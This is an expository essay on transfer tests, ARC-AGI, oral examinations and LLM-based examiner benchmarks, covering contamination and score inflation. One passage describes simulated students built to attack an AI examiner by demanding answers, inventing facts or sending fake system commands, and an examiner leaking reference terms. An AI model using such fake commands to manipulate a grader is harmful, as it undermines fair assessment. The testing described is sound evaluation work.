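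A student who fails a transfer problem may therefore have all the knowledge it requires. An examiner can check this by offering a hint afterwards, as Gick and Holyoak did. But if an exam included a puzzle of this type every year, coaches would give students a hint beforehand, telling them to look for forces that can converge, and the puzzle would then test whether students remembered the advice. So the designer has to change the underlying principle each year, as well as the story.

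### Near and far transfer

Researchers often call transfer "near" or "far" without agreeing on what those terms mean. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, argue that this is one reason psychologists have disagreed for a century about how often transfer happens. They break the distance between learning and testing into six dimensions of context. The examples below are based on theirs.

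| Dimension | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Mice, then rats | Science, then art |
| Physical context | The same classroom | School, then the beach |
| Time | The same session | Years later |
| Purpose | Both academic | Academic, then play |
| Social context | Alone both times | Alone, then in a large group |
| Modality | Both written, in the same format | A lecture, then wood carving |

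Barnett and Ceci also classify what transfers. The skill may be a fixed procedure or a general principle, and the researcher may look for improvement in speed, accuracy or approach. Tasks also differ in their memory demands. A person may have to recall the right principle, recognize that it applies and carry it out, or only carry it out.

In this scheme, the tumour puzzle is far from the fortress story in knowledge domain but near it in almost every other way. The students read both in the same session, alone and on paper, and most still missed the connection. The hint removed most of the need to recognize that the story applied.

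Template variants such as those in GSM-Symbolic change almost nothing on any of the scheme's dimensions, so they test very near transfer at most.

### Tests that include something new to learn

The usual transfer test has students solve an unfamiliar problem without outside help. Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, call this "sequestered problem solving" and argue that it misses much of what education does. In one study they describe, fifth-graders and college students had to plan how to protect bald eagles. Both groups wrote poor plans. But when the researchers asked what they would need to find out, the college students asked about ecosystems, while the fifth-graders asked mostly about individual eagles. The college students were better prepared to learn about the problem, although their plans did not show it.

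Bransford and Schwartz propose testing *preparation for future learning*. The test contains something new to learn, and the examiner looks at how well people use it.

Schwartz and Martin (2004) tried this with ninth-graders in *Inventing to Prepare for Future Learning*. The lesson was about comparing results from different sets of data, such as whether a high jumper or a long jumper had beaten a record by more. The standard method is to divide each result's distance from the average by the typical spread of results. Some students had to invent their own method, and generally did not find the standard one. The others saw a correct method and practised it.

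Everyone later took a test with a difficult problem on this topic. For half of the students in each group, an earlier page of the test also included a worked example that showed how to solve such a problem. This made four groups:

| Lesson | Worked example in the test | No worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a method | About 60% solved the problem | About 30% |
| Saw and practised a method | About 30% | About 30% |

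Students who had tried to invent a method did about twice as well as the others when the test included a worked example, but the two groups did about equally well when it didn't. An ordinary test, which has no worked example, would have missed the difference.

It is difficult to coach students for a test like this because the material they have to learn is in the test. A coach who doesn't know the material can only teach students to learn from examples, which is itself a useful ability. It's unclear how widely the result applies, since it comes from one experiment on one topic. The test also needs new material each time it is given.

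### Learning a language from one grammar book

AI evaluators can supply new material in a model's prompt. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) did this with Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Models received a word list, a few hundred translated sentences and extracts from a linguist's grammar book, and then had to translate new sentences. One of the researchers learned Kalamang from the same materials to provide a human comparison.

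The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the sequences of characters in a translation match those in a correct one. The best model at the time scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, while the person scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person.

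This benchmark has an advantage over most transfer tests because evaluators can first ask for translations without the book. A model that fails badly doesn't know much Kalamang, so any improvement after it receives the book shows what it learned during the test. Evaluators need to repeat this check for each new model, because the grammar book is free online and may enter training data.

A model given a book may not learn from the part the evaluator has in mind. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's grammatical explanations from its translated example sentences. Almost all of the benefit came from the examples. The models had learned to translate, but their scores were weak evidence that they could study a grammar and apply its rules.

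### Chained arithmetic problems

An unfamiliar problem can also be a new combination of familiar parts. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) joined pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In one pair, the first problem's answer is 6, the number of female unicorns in Scotland. The second problem uses that 6 as the volume of Peter's locker in cubic inches. Peter's locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

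If a model solves the first problems with accuracy S₁ and the second problems with accuracy S₂, it should solve about S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. A model with 90% accuracy on each should get 81%. The researchers called any difference from this prediction the *reasoning gap*:

Δ = S_pair − S₁ × S₂

GPT-4o fell short of the prediction by only 1.1 points, but GPT-4o mini, which did nearly as well on GSM8K, fell short by 14.2. The shortfall was 4.9 points for the larger Llama 3 model and 27.5 for the smaller one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model trained specially for mathematics, solved more than 80% of difficult high-school competition problems but less than 60% of these pairs.

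Memorized answers were probably not the main cause, because most models did about as well on the second problems alone as on the original versions with different numbers. But many made more mistakes on the first problem when another followed it, and many failed the second even after solving the first.

In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on GSM8K's practice problems. Its scores on both ordinary and chained problems rose over the first 100 training steps. By step 400, its score on ordinary problems had risen further, but its score on chained problems had fallen. The experiment produced score inflation under controlled conditions, without training on the test's own questions. The problems are now mainly of historical interest, since the best models of 2024 already had little trouble with them.

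### The puzzles of ARC-AGI

The best-known transfer test for AI is ARC-AGI, originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how well it performs any particular task.

A puzzle in version 1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, every blue square might move down until it touches a red line. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing the answers to old puzzles doesn't help.

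To make puzzles that are new but need no special knowledge, the designers try to rely only on *core knowledge*, which psychologists believe people have from early childhood. It includes the idea that objects persist and can collide, and simple geometry such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says in *ARC-AGI-3* that designers of the latest version also had to avoid words, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green meaning "go".

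Version 1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best contest score rose to 53.5%, largely through *test-time training*, which adjusts a model on each puzzle's examples before it answers. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using long chains of reasoning, at very high cost.

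Version 2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with more steps, so people took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average instead of 30.

The foundation replaced the format itself in version 3 because it suspected that developers had trained models on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not they meant to target the test. A model can write new puzzles, attempt them, check its answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times could cover most of the rules a private puzzle might use. Keeping the test puzzles private offers little protection if they closely resemble the public ones.

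The foundation's main published clue came from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Its reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of imitations, because the colour code is public and appears wherever people discuss the puzzles.

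### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

There are 135 games in three sets:

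- **25 public games** show what the format is like. The foundation doesn't report official scores on them.
- **55 semi-private games** test commercial models, with a small risk of a leak.
- **55 fully private games** are for an annual contest in which the systems run offline.

Version 2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. Version 3 has more private games than public ones, and the private games are deliberately harder and mostly use different mechanics. Game designers also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

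The scoring rewards players for learning quickly. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more.

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried, not that most people can finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. The *h* in the formula comes only from people who completed the level, so a score of 100% is well above what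 an average member of the public would get.

### Scores and costs in late 2026

AI systems now do very well on all three versions. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on version 1, at $11.64 a puzzle. A year earlier, o3 had achieved a similar score at an estimated $4,500 a puzzle. In a study by LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), people solved an average of 64% of version 1's public evaluation puzzles.

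On version 2, the winning contest score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen built the winning system and that four teams passed 85%. These systems run offline on modest hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard using four mid-range graphics chips for 12 hours. Before releasing version 2, the foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people to make sure each one was solvable.

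Scores on version 3 rose fastest. The best commercial model scored 0.5% when version 3 was released. The table shows results on the semi-private games by December 2026.

| Model | Standard setup | Developer's own memory system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's system also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's run cost about $26,000 in the standard setup and $19,000 with OpenAI's system, or roughly $470 and $340 a game. In the standard setup, more reasoning lowered the cost because the model finished in fewer moves. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96%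 of levels.

The offline contest on the fully private games had a winning score of 72.56%, according to Faisal.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving reasoning and condensing the history tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games. Scores with these settings are arguably the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move.

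Software written around particular games may not help a model on other games. A team at Duke University built a system for three public games, and the foundation then tried it with Claude Opus 4.6 on others. The system raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another. The second game was also much harder for people, so it's not clear how much of the failure came from the system's narrow design. The foundation excludes such systems from its official leaderboard because they can reflect the designer's understanding of the games instead of the model's.

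### General skill or practice on similar puzzles

These results could mean that models have become much better at working out unfamiliar rules. The official games are secret and differ from the public ones, and a model has to discover each game's goal on its own. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned what it saw into compact rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. Frieder's system also keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, and it doesn't train on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for version 3.

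The other reading is that developers have trained models on many similar games. Small models provide some evidence that this can work, at least on the older puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch only on ARC puzzles, including the examples in the test puzzles but not the answers to those puzzles. It solved 44% of version 1's public evaluation puzzles. Vakde notes that every concept in those puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The same approach solved only 7% of version 2.

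The change from version 2 to version 3 also seems to support this reading. Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on version 2, but the model scored 0.4% on version 3. The severe scoring formula can't explain this low score, because finishing only the first level of a six-level game at human speed would earn almost 5% for that game. But version 3 also requires exploration and a long memory, which the grid puzzles did not, so the model may have learned a real skill that was too narrow for the new test.

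Since then, developers have had time both to improve their models and to build practice games, and either could explain the rapid rise in scores. The secret games make it unlikely that models memorized solutions, particularly in the offline contest. However, contest entrants prepare specifically for this kind of game, so their results are weak evidence of skill on other kinds of problems. Commercial models have no special software in the standard setup, but their developers don't publish what they trained the models on. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, called the model impressive but said the key unanswered question was how robustly it can build such rules.

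Both readings can be partly true. A model that has practised on thousands of invented games may have learned to test one control at a time, which is useful almost anywhere. It may also have learned that a shrinking bar at the edge of the screen usually counts the remaining moves, which is useful mainly in games like these. Current scores can't distinguish the general skill from the game-specific knowledge. A better test would require the same exploration in a form that no developer expected, such as a text-based simulation of an unfamiliar machine.

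### Distance from what a model already knows

Any transfer test depends on how unfamiliar its problems are to the test taker. An examiner can estimate this for a pupil from the syllabus, textbooks and past papers. Researchers can also ask test takers whether they already know a problem. In one experiment, Gick and Holyoak discarded the answers of a student who already knew the solution to the tumour puzzle.

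It is mostly unknown how far a test problem is from what a model has been trained on. The training data may include more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, along with practice problems that the public never sees, so a task that seems strange to its designer may resemble many in the training data. Chollet adds that a task can be new to a system but not to the people who built it. If they anticipated that kind of task, they deserve some of the credit when the system solves it.

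Evaluators can partly work around this. They can test a model before giving it new material, as with Kalamang, but that works only when the missing knowledge is easy to identify. A model is unlikely to fail so clearly on a test of exploration, because the test doesn't depend on a single fact or language that the model could lack. The foundation's comparison of program lengths shows how much the games differ from one another, but not how much they differ from a developer's private practice games.

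Even a truly new task doesn't stay new for long. AI systems took five years to score above 85% on version 1 and less than two years on version 2. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on version 3 about six months after that version was released. Building version 3 required a small game studio and testing 414 candidate games on nearly 500 people. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release version 4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

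## Oral examinations of students and of language models

In an oral examination, or *viva*, the examiner can think of new questions during the test in response to what the candidate has just said, which isn't possible with a fixed set of transfer problems. *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, traces the method back to medieval universities. Universities still use it for doctoral theses, and medical schools use it to test clinical reasoning.

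### What follow-up questions add

An examiner usually starts with a prepared question and a list of what a good answer contains. Suppose the question asks for the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 6 and 8. A student who has memorized the ratios in the Massachusetts preparation book will answer 10, which would get full marks on a written test. In an oral exam, the examiner can ask why the answer is 10. The examiner can also change a premise, by making the short sides 4 and 5 or by widening the right angle and asking whether the third side gets longer. If the student says that "the squares add up", the examiner can ask which squares, and why they add up only in this kind of triangle.

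Students can't rely on memorized replies for long in an oral examination because the number of possible conversations grows quickly. If the examiner has five reasonable follow-ups at each of three steps, a single opening question can lead to 5³ = 125 conversations. A student who understands the theorem being tested doesn't have to prepare for each one. Coaches can still exploit an examiner's habits, such as always asking for a definition and then an example.

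### Examiner disagreement, bias and cost

The National Board of Medical Examiners, which tests American doctors, used oral questioning in its first examination in 1916. According to a description quoted in *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination*, each candidate spent 80 minutes with one patient and 20 minutes with each of two others, then answered questions about the first patient's history and diagnosis. The patients had 14 different conditions, from typhoid to diabetes, so some candidates had harder cases than others.

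The board dropped its bedside orals in the 1960s. Three studies published between 1967 and 1971 criticized high-stakes oral examinations for their low reliability, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

Modern oral examinations with set cases and marking criteria do better. A systematic review of medical education, *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, found a median reliability of 0.75, with a range from 0.52 to 0.99. It estimates that an oral needs 6 to 10 cases or examiners to reach 0.80. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, shows what this implies about a single case. If one case has reliability *r*, then *n* similar cases together have reliability

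R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If an examination with eight cases has a reliability of 0.80, one with a single case has a reliability of only about 0.33, and one with three cases, the number each candidate had in 1916, has a reliability of 0.60. The 1916 examination was probably below 0.60, because it had none of the modern safeguards.

Some of the error comes from differences between examiners. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a study of a British clinical examination in which examiners' strictness or leniency changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. Examiners may also give too much weight to first or last impressions, let one good quality influence how they judge the others, or favour candidates they like. *Faculty perspectives on the use of standardized versus non-standardized oral examinations* reports that standard content and a rubric make marking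 more objective. In the systematic review, training or standardization raised examiners' agreement from 0.49 to 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Standardization also reduced racial disparities in grades.

Standardizing an oral examination removes some of what makes it useful. An examiner who reads every question from a script gives candidates a more equal test but cannot follow up on an unexpected answer.

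The systematic review found that oral and written scores correlated at between 0.10 and 0.74, and it concludes that orals measure distinct skills such as clinical reasoning and communication. But random error also lowers correlations. If an oral has a reliability of 0.52 and a written test has a reliability of 0.90, their scores would correlate at only about √(0.52 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68 even if both measured the same ability. Error alone could therefore explain the higher correlations in the review, but probably not the lowest ones.

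The review also reports that pass rates rose from 75% to 100% over repeated assessments, which could reflect either learning or familiarity with the format.

Oral examinations also take a lot of time. Challen and Zilles cite a recent report of 20 hours spent examining 40 students. At that rate, a course with 400 students would need 200 hours. Instructors of some large courses have managed by training teaching assistants as examiners and marking only pass or fail.

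### Oral examinations after ChatGPT

The pandemic led computing departments to experiment with oral examinations, and language models then gave them a stronger reason to use them. Students can now hand in essays or programs that a model wrote, so written coursework is weaker evidence of what they know. Challen and Zilles describe the in-person oral as one of the few formats that a model cannot complete for a student. When the oral is held online, however, the student can pass each question to a chatbot.

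Challen and Zilles, who teach at the University of Illinois, built a typed examination designed to ask follow-up questions, as an oral examination does, without the cost of human examiners. It uses two programs, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The *interviewer* talks to the student, while a hidden *evaluator* holds the rubric and reference answers. After each message from the student, the evaluator compares the whole conversation with the rubric, updates the student's marks, and tells the interviewer whether to probe further or move on. The interviewer then writes the next question. It never receives the reference answers, so students should not be able to get it to reveal them.

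The rubric gives students less credit when they need more help. In a question on the Turing test, for example, one criterion requires the student to explain that an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine. Students meet the criterion if they volunteer this after a general prompt. They meet it only partially if the interviewer has to ask who takes part, and they get no credit for repeating what the interviewer has told them.

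### Simulated students and an invented subject

Challen and Zilles first tested the system on 11 simulated students, which were language models told what to know and how to behave. Five cooperated with the interviewer and had different levels of knowledge. The other six had none and used tactics such as demanding the answer, inventing facts or sending fake system commands.

A model playing a student who has never heard of the Turing test may still describe the test correctly, because the model learned about it in training. A good grade could then mean either that the examiner is too generous or that the model knows too much. Challen and Zilles therefore invented the Korvath Procedure, a fictional method for deciding whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself. The simulated students could know only what their instructions told them about it.

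All 11 received the expected grade, and 619 automatic checks of the conversations found no failures. But Challen and Zilles had revised the system until it behaved as they wanted, so these results do not show how often it would fail with a new kind of student.

Challen and Zilles then used the system in a course with 11 students, where the grades did not count. The median attempt cost $0.27. The system gave its top grade to 20 of the 40 attempts it graded. When Claude Fable 5 later graded the finished transcripts, it gave the top grade to only two. Challen and Zilles also had GPT-5.2, which had graded the live conversations, grade the transcripts from scratch. Its new grades matched Claude's 65% of the time but matched its own live grades only about a third of the time. The leniency therefore seems to have come from grading during the conversation, not from the choice of model. It's hard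 to say which grades were right, since Challen and Zilles agreed on only six of the ten transcripts they both graded.

Challen and Zilles traced part of the problem by adding a simulated student who knew everything but revealed only one fact per question. The evaluator put terms from the reference material into its guidance to the interviewer, which passed them on to the student. The student then got the top grade, although the rubric allowed at most the second-highest of four. A fresh reading of the whole transcript gave the third-highest. They now plan to base the final grade on the finished transcript and use the live marks only to steer the conversation.

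### A medical viva for AI models

An oral examination can test how a model gathers information as well as how it defends an answer. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) introduced VivaBench, a benchmark in which the model questions a simulated patient. It has 990 cases drawn from published medical case reports and checked by clinicians. The results cover six models from early 2025 on the 934 cases that all of them completed.

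In one case, the model learns that a 28-year-old man has pain in his upper abdomen and normal vital signs. It then goes through these steps:

1. **History.** The model asks about the pain. It began suddenly that day, is severe and constant, and spreads to the back. The patient feels sick but has not vomited, and he drinks beer twice a week.
2. **Examination.** The model asks for an abdominal examination, which finds tenderness and mild guarding, a tensing of the muscles.
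3. **Provisional diagnosis.** The model puts its confidence in pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, at 0.7. It gives 0.2 to a peptic ulcer and 0.1 to inflammation of the stomach lining.
4. **Tests.** The model orders blood tests, and two pancreatic enzymes turn out to be very high. It has also written that an ultrasound scan is indicated, but it never orders one.
5. **Final diagnosis.** The model answers pancreatitis with a confidence of 1.0.

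The patient did have pancreatitis, but a duodenal ulcer had caused it by blocking the outlet from the pancreas. The model had considered an ulcer but stopped looking once the blood tests supported its first idea.

Models can make up to 20 requests per case, including at most ten questions about history and three requests each for laboratory tests and scans. They can list up to five diagnoses. An exact match has the right diagnostic code, while an approximate match may be a closely related condition or an accepted alternative. The table shows how often each model's first-choice diagnosis was correct, both in the viva and when the model received all the information at once.

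| Model | Exact, viva | Exact, all information | Approximate, viva | Approximate, all information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 69% | 75% | 93% |
| o4-mini | 32% | 63% | 74% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 61% | 71% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23% | 52% | 70% | 91% |
| Qwen 3 | 21% | 47% | 68% | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 16% | 60% | 65% | 92% |

Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models had the necessary knowledge but were poor at gathering information. The table probably exaggerates this weakness, because a correct diagnosis in the viva counted only if the model had also ordered a relevant test. That requirement didn't apply when the model received everything at once, so some of the gap comes from the scoring.

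The simulated patient can also give misleading information. The program reports any symptom missing from the original report as absent, and common tests as normal unless the case specifies otherwise.

Chiu and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by cause. It attributed 348 to pursuing unsuitable diagnoses, 291 to stopping too early, 90 to inadequate tests and nine to coding errors. In a small comparison, four clinicians working on 14 cases included the right diagnosis among their first three 68% of the time before any tests, compared with 52% for the models.

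The case reports were already public, so Chiu and colleagues checked for memorization by giving the models the title and first sentence of each report and asking for the second sentence. No model reproduced a second sentence exactly. This makes word-for-word memorization unlikely, but a model could still have memorized the cause that a report gave for an unusual set of symptoms.

### Interviews that start from benchmark questions

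Other researchers have built examiners that question a model about its answers. *KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses one copy of GPT-4 to ask questions and another to mark the replies. The conversation begins with a question from an existing benchmark and continues on the same topic for up to five rounds. The second copy marks each reply for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and can end the conversation early if a reply is very poor.

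To test whether this exposes contamination, Yu and colleagues trained versions of the small model Llama 2 7B on the test questions of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Some versions were trained on the questions during *pre-training*, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and others during *fine-tuning*, when it learns from example conversations.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Fixed questions | Interview |
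|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without the test | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| Saw the test in fine-tuning | 69.8 | 56.1 |
| Saw the test in pre-training | 76.8 | 51.2 |
| Standard chat version | 57.8 | 77.9 |

Training on the test raised scores on the fixed questions by as much as 24 points but lowered scores in the interview, which is strong evidence that the extra points did not reflect usable knowledge. However, the interview also measures how well a model converses. The standard chat version outscored the first model in the table by only 5 points on the fixed questions but by nearly 12 in the interview. The models trained on the test often wandered off topic, so some of their losses in the interview may reflect damage to their conversation skills.

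*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o as an examiner that rewrites the opening question, gives hints after wrong answers and then asks a follow-up. On mathematics problems, the examiner asks for the reasoning behind a correct answer, or about the concept that seems to have caused a mistake.

When Kim and colleagues trained the small model OLMoE on the test questions of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, it solved 84% of the original questions but only 8% of the rewritten ones. A version trained on separate practice questions solved 10% of the originals and 5% of the rewritten ones. The examiner's rewriting caused this fall, not its follow-up questions. In one problem, it replaced "1.5 cups of flour" with "y cups". The result supports using generated variants more than it supports oral examination, and part of the fall may have occurred because the rewritten questions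 were harder.

*JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 to write follow-up questions from facts connected to the original questions. As in an adaptive written test, earlier answers determine the difficulty. A correct answer earns 1 point on an easy question, 1.5 on a medium one and 2 on a hard one. The next questions are easy if the average score per question is 0.5 or less, medium if it is above 0.5 but no more than 1, and hard if it is above 1. A model that answers two of three medium questions correctly averages (1.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 1, so it gets medium questions again.

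After the interview, the examiner writes advice for the model, which then answers the original questions again. GPT-4.1's score on MedQA, a medical benchmark, rose from 85.0% to 92.4% on the second attempt. Shi and colleagues take such gains as evidence that the interview found real weaknesses. But the advice may have contained useful hints about those questions. The gains also don't show that the interview measures ability better than the fixed test.

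In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) look for contradictions in a model's explanation. In their example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers, and the model is asked who is giving. The model explains that the Jewish guest is giving items but then chooses the Sikh guest. The examiner breaks the explanation into short statements and turns those about the same person or thing into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is donating items giving?". It also predicts how the model should answer if its explanation is consistent.

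Human raters gave their top rating to 45.0% of the best version's follow-up questions, compared with 38.3% when a language model wrote them without this procedure. The trial used only 20 starting questions, so there were about 40 follow-ups in one group and 60 in the other. The standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so chance could easily explain a difference of 6.7 points. The trial also didn't measure what the follow-ups revealed about the models.

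| System | Who asks | How it chooses follow-ups | What changed compared with fixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIEval | GPT-4, with a second copy marking | Continues the topic from the last reply | Models trained on the test lost their advantage |
| LLM-as-an-Interviewer | GPT-4o | Asks for reasons, or about the likely cause of a mistake | Rewritten openings removed most of the advantage, and hints raised scores |
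| JudgeAgent | GPT-4.1 | Uses related facts, at a difficulty set by earlier answers | Scores on the original questions rose after advice |
| Cross-Examiner | A language model such as Llama 3 | Looks for statements that may conflict | Not measured for the models under test |

### Fluent answers and false reasoning

A student who can defend an answer fluently probably understands it, because it's hard to invent connected reasons on the spot. This inference is much weaker for a language model, which has learned to imitate explanations from an enormous number of examples. Villa and colleagues also cite evidence that models' explanations can be plausible without reflecting what influenced their answers.

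An interview in Kim and colleagues' study shows the difference. Llama 3.1 70B had reached the right answer to a problem, and GPT-4o asked how it would find *a*, *b* and *c* from these equations:

ab = 52, ac = 234, bc = 72

Dividing the second equation by the first gives c/b = 9/2, which leads to b² = 16 and b = 4. Llama wrote c/b = 9/4, which led to b² = 32, and then gave the square root of 32 as 4. The second mistake cancelled the first, so Llama still reached the correct value of b, and the rest of its explanation looked orderly. GPT-4o called the explanation "generally correct" and criticized a step that Llama had not taken. Llama agreed that its explanation had inconsistencies, thanked GPT-4o, and repeated both mistakes.

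An examiner can get better evidence by changing the numbers to ab = 60, ac = 84 and bc = 35. A candidate who worked backwards from a known answer would no longer have one to aim for, and the examiner can check the new answer (a = 12, b = 5, c = 7) without judging the explanation. With models, follow-up questions with checkable answers are therefore more useful than requests for reasons alone.

Consistency is also only partial evidence that a model's answers are correct. If a model contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is wrong, but Llama's two explanations were consistent and both wrong. A model may change a correct answer because the examiner objects. To detect this, the examiner has to challenge some correct answers as well as wrong ones.

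### Examiners that give away answers or prefer their own style

An examiner who challenges only wrong answers also tells the candidate which ones to change. On a question with four options, a model that guesses has a 25% chance of being right. If it gets two more tries after being told it is wrong, its chance rises to 75% even if it learns nothing else.

Kim and colleagues told their examiner not to reveal answers, but its hints still raised scores. After two rounds, GPT-4o rose from 44% to 64% on MATH, and Llama 3.1 70B from 25% to 55%. Using feedback well is a skill, but these later scores also depend on the quality of the hints.

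Examiner models make other mistakes. Researchers judged 86% of GPT-4o's feedback and 94% of its follow-up questions to be sound, compared with 58% and 62% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o sometimes criticized things the candidate had got right, or treated the reference solution as the only acceptable one.

A model that marks answers may also favour those in its own style, which is a particular concern when the same model both examines and competes, as GPT-4o did in Kim and colleagues' study and GPT-4.1 did in JudgeAgent. Yu and colleagues reduced the risk by saving the conversations and having different models mark them. The markers had different preferences, but their overall results correlated strongly. They could still share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between answer length and score when a model marked single answers,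 and a weaker one after several rounds of questioning.

Weak examiners also limit how difficult an interview can be. KIEval starts interviews only from questions its examiner can answer, which reduces marking errors but leaves out the questions most likely to test a stronger candidate.

### Comparing candidates who got different questions

Even with the same examiner and opening question, different replies lead to different follow-ups. An adaptive written test can adjust for differences between questions because the testing agency already knows how hard each one is, but the difficulty of a follow-up that an examiner has just invented is unknown.

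The follow-ups also depend on how well the candidate is doing. Kim and colleagues started interviews with 80 questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations. GPT-4o received 54 follow-ups that depended on its earlier reply, while a weaker model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, received 44. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o answered 99% of follow-ups correctly after solving the opening problem but 17% after failing it. The two groups of follow-ups required different things, so a single average would be hard to interpret.

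More rounds don't always make the scores more stable, either. Kim and colleagues repeated the same interviews five times. For explanations of scientific and technical topics, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 2.4 points in the first round to 0.8 in the fifth, but for mathematics problems it rose from 3.6 to 7.0. In oral exams of people, the usual remedy for unstable scores is to add cases rather than ask more about the same one.

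Kim and colleagues say their follow-up questions are meant to reveal how a model behaves, not to compare accuracy across models. An evaluator who needs a ranking can give every model the same opening questions and the same changes of premise, and score those separately. The examiner could then use the remaining questions to find out why a model failed.

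## Performance tests, from medical stations to AI agents

In a *performance test*, students do the work itself or a realistic sample of it, such as examining a patient, running an experiment or writing a report. A medical student might take a patient's blood pressure, for example, instead of telling an oral examiner how to do it. Coaching should do less harm here, because preparing for the test largely means practising the work. But each task takes so long that a test can include only a few, which makes it easier to prepare for.

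### A circuit of medical stations

For much of the twentieth century, medical schools tested clinical skill with the "long case", which judged a candidate on a single patient (Rangiah, *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*, 2026). By the 1970s, examiners often added several short cases. According to *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, these tests mostly covered physical examination and neglected history taking (asking patients about their symptoms and past illnesses). In a 1974 critique, John Stokes recommended that examiners use a checklist to make marking more reliable.

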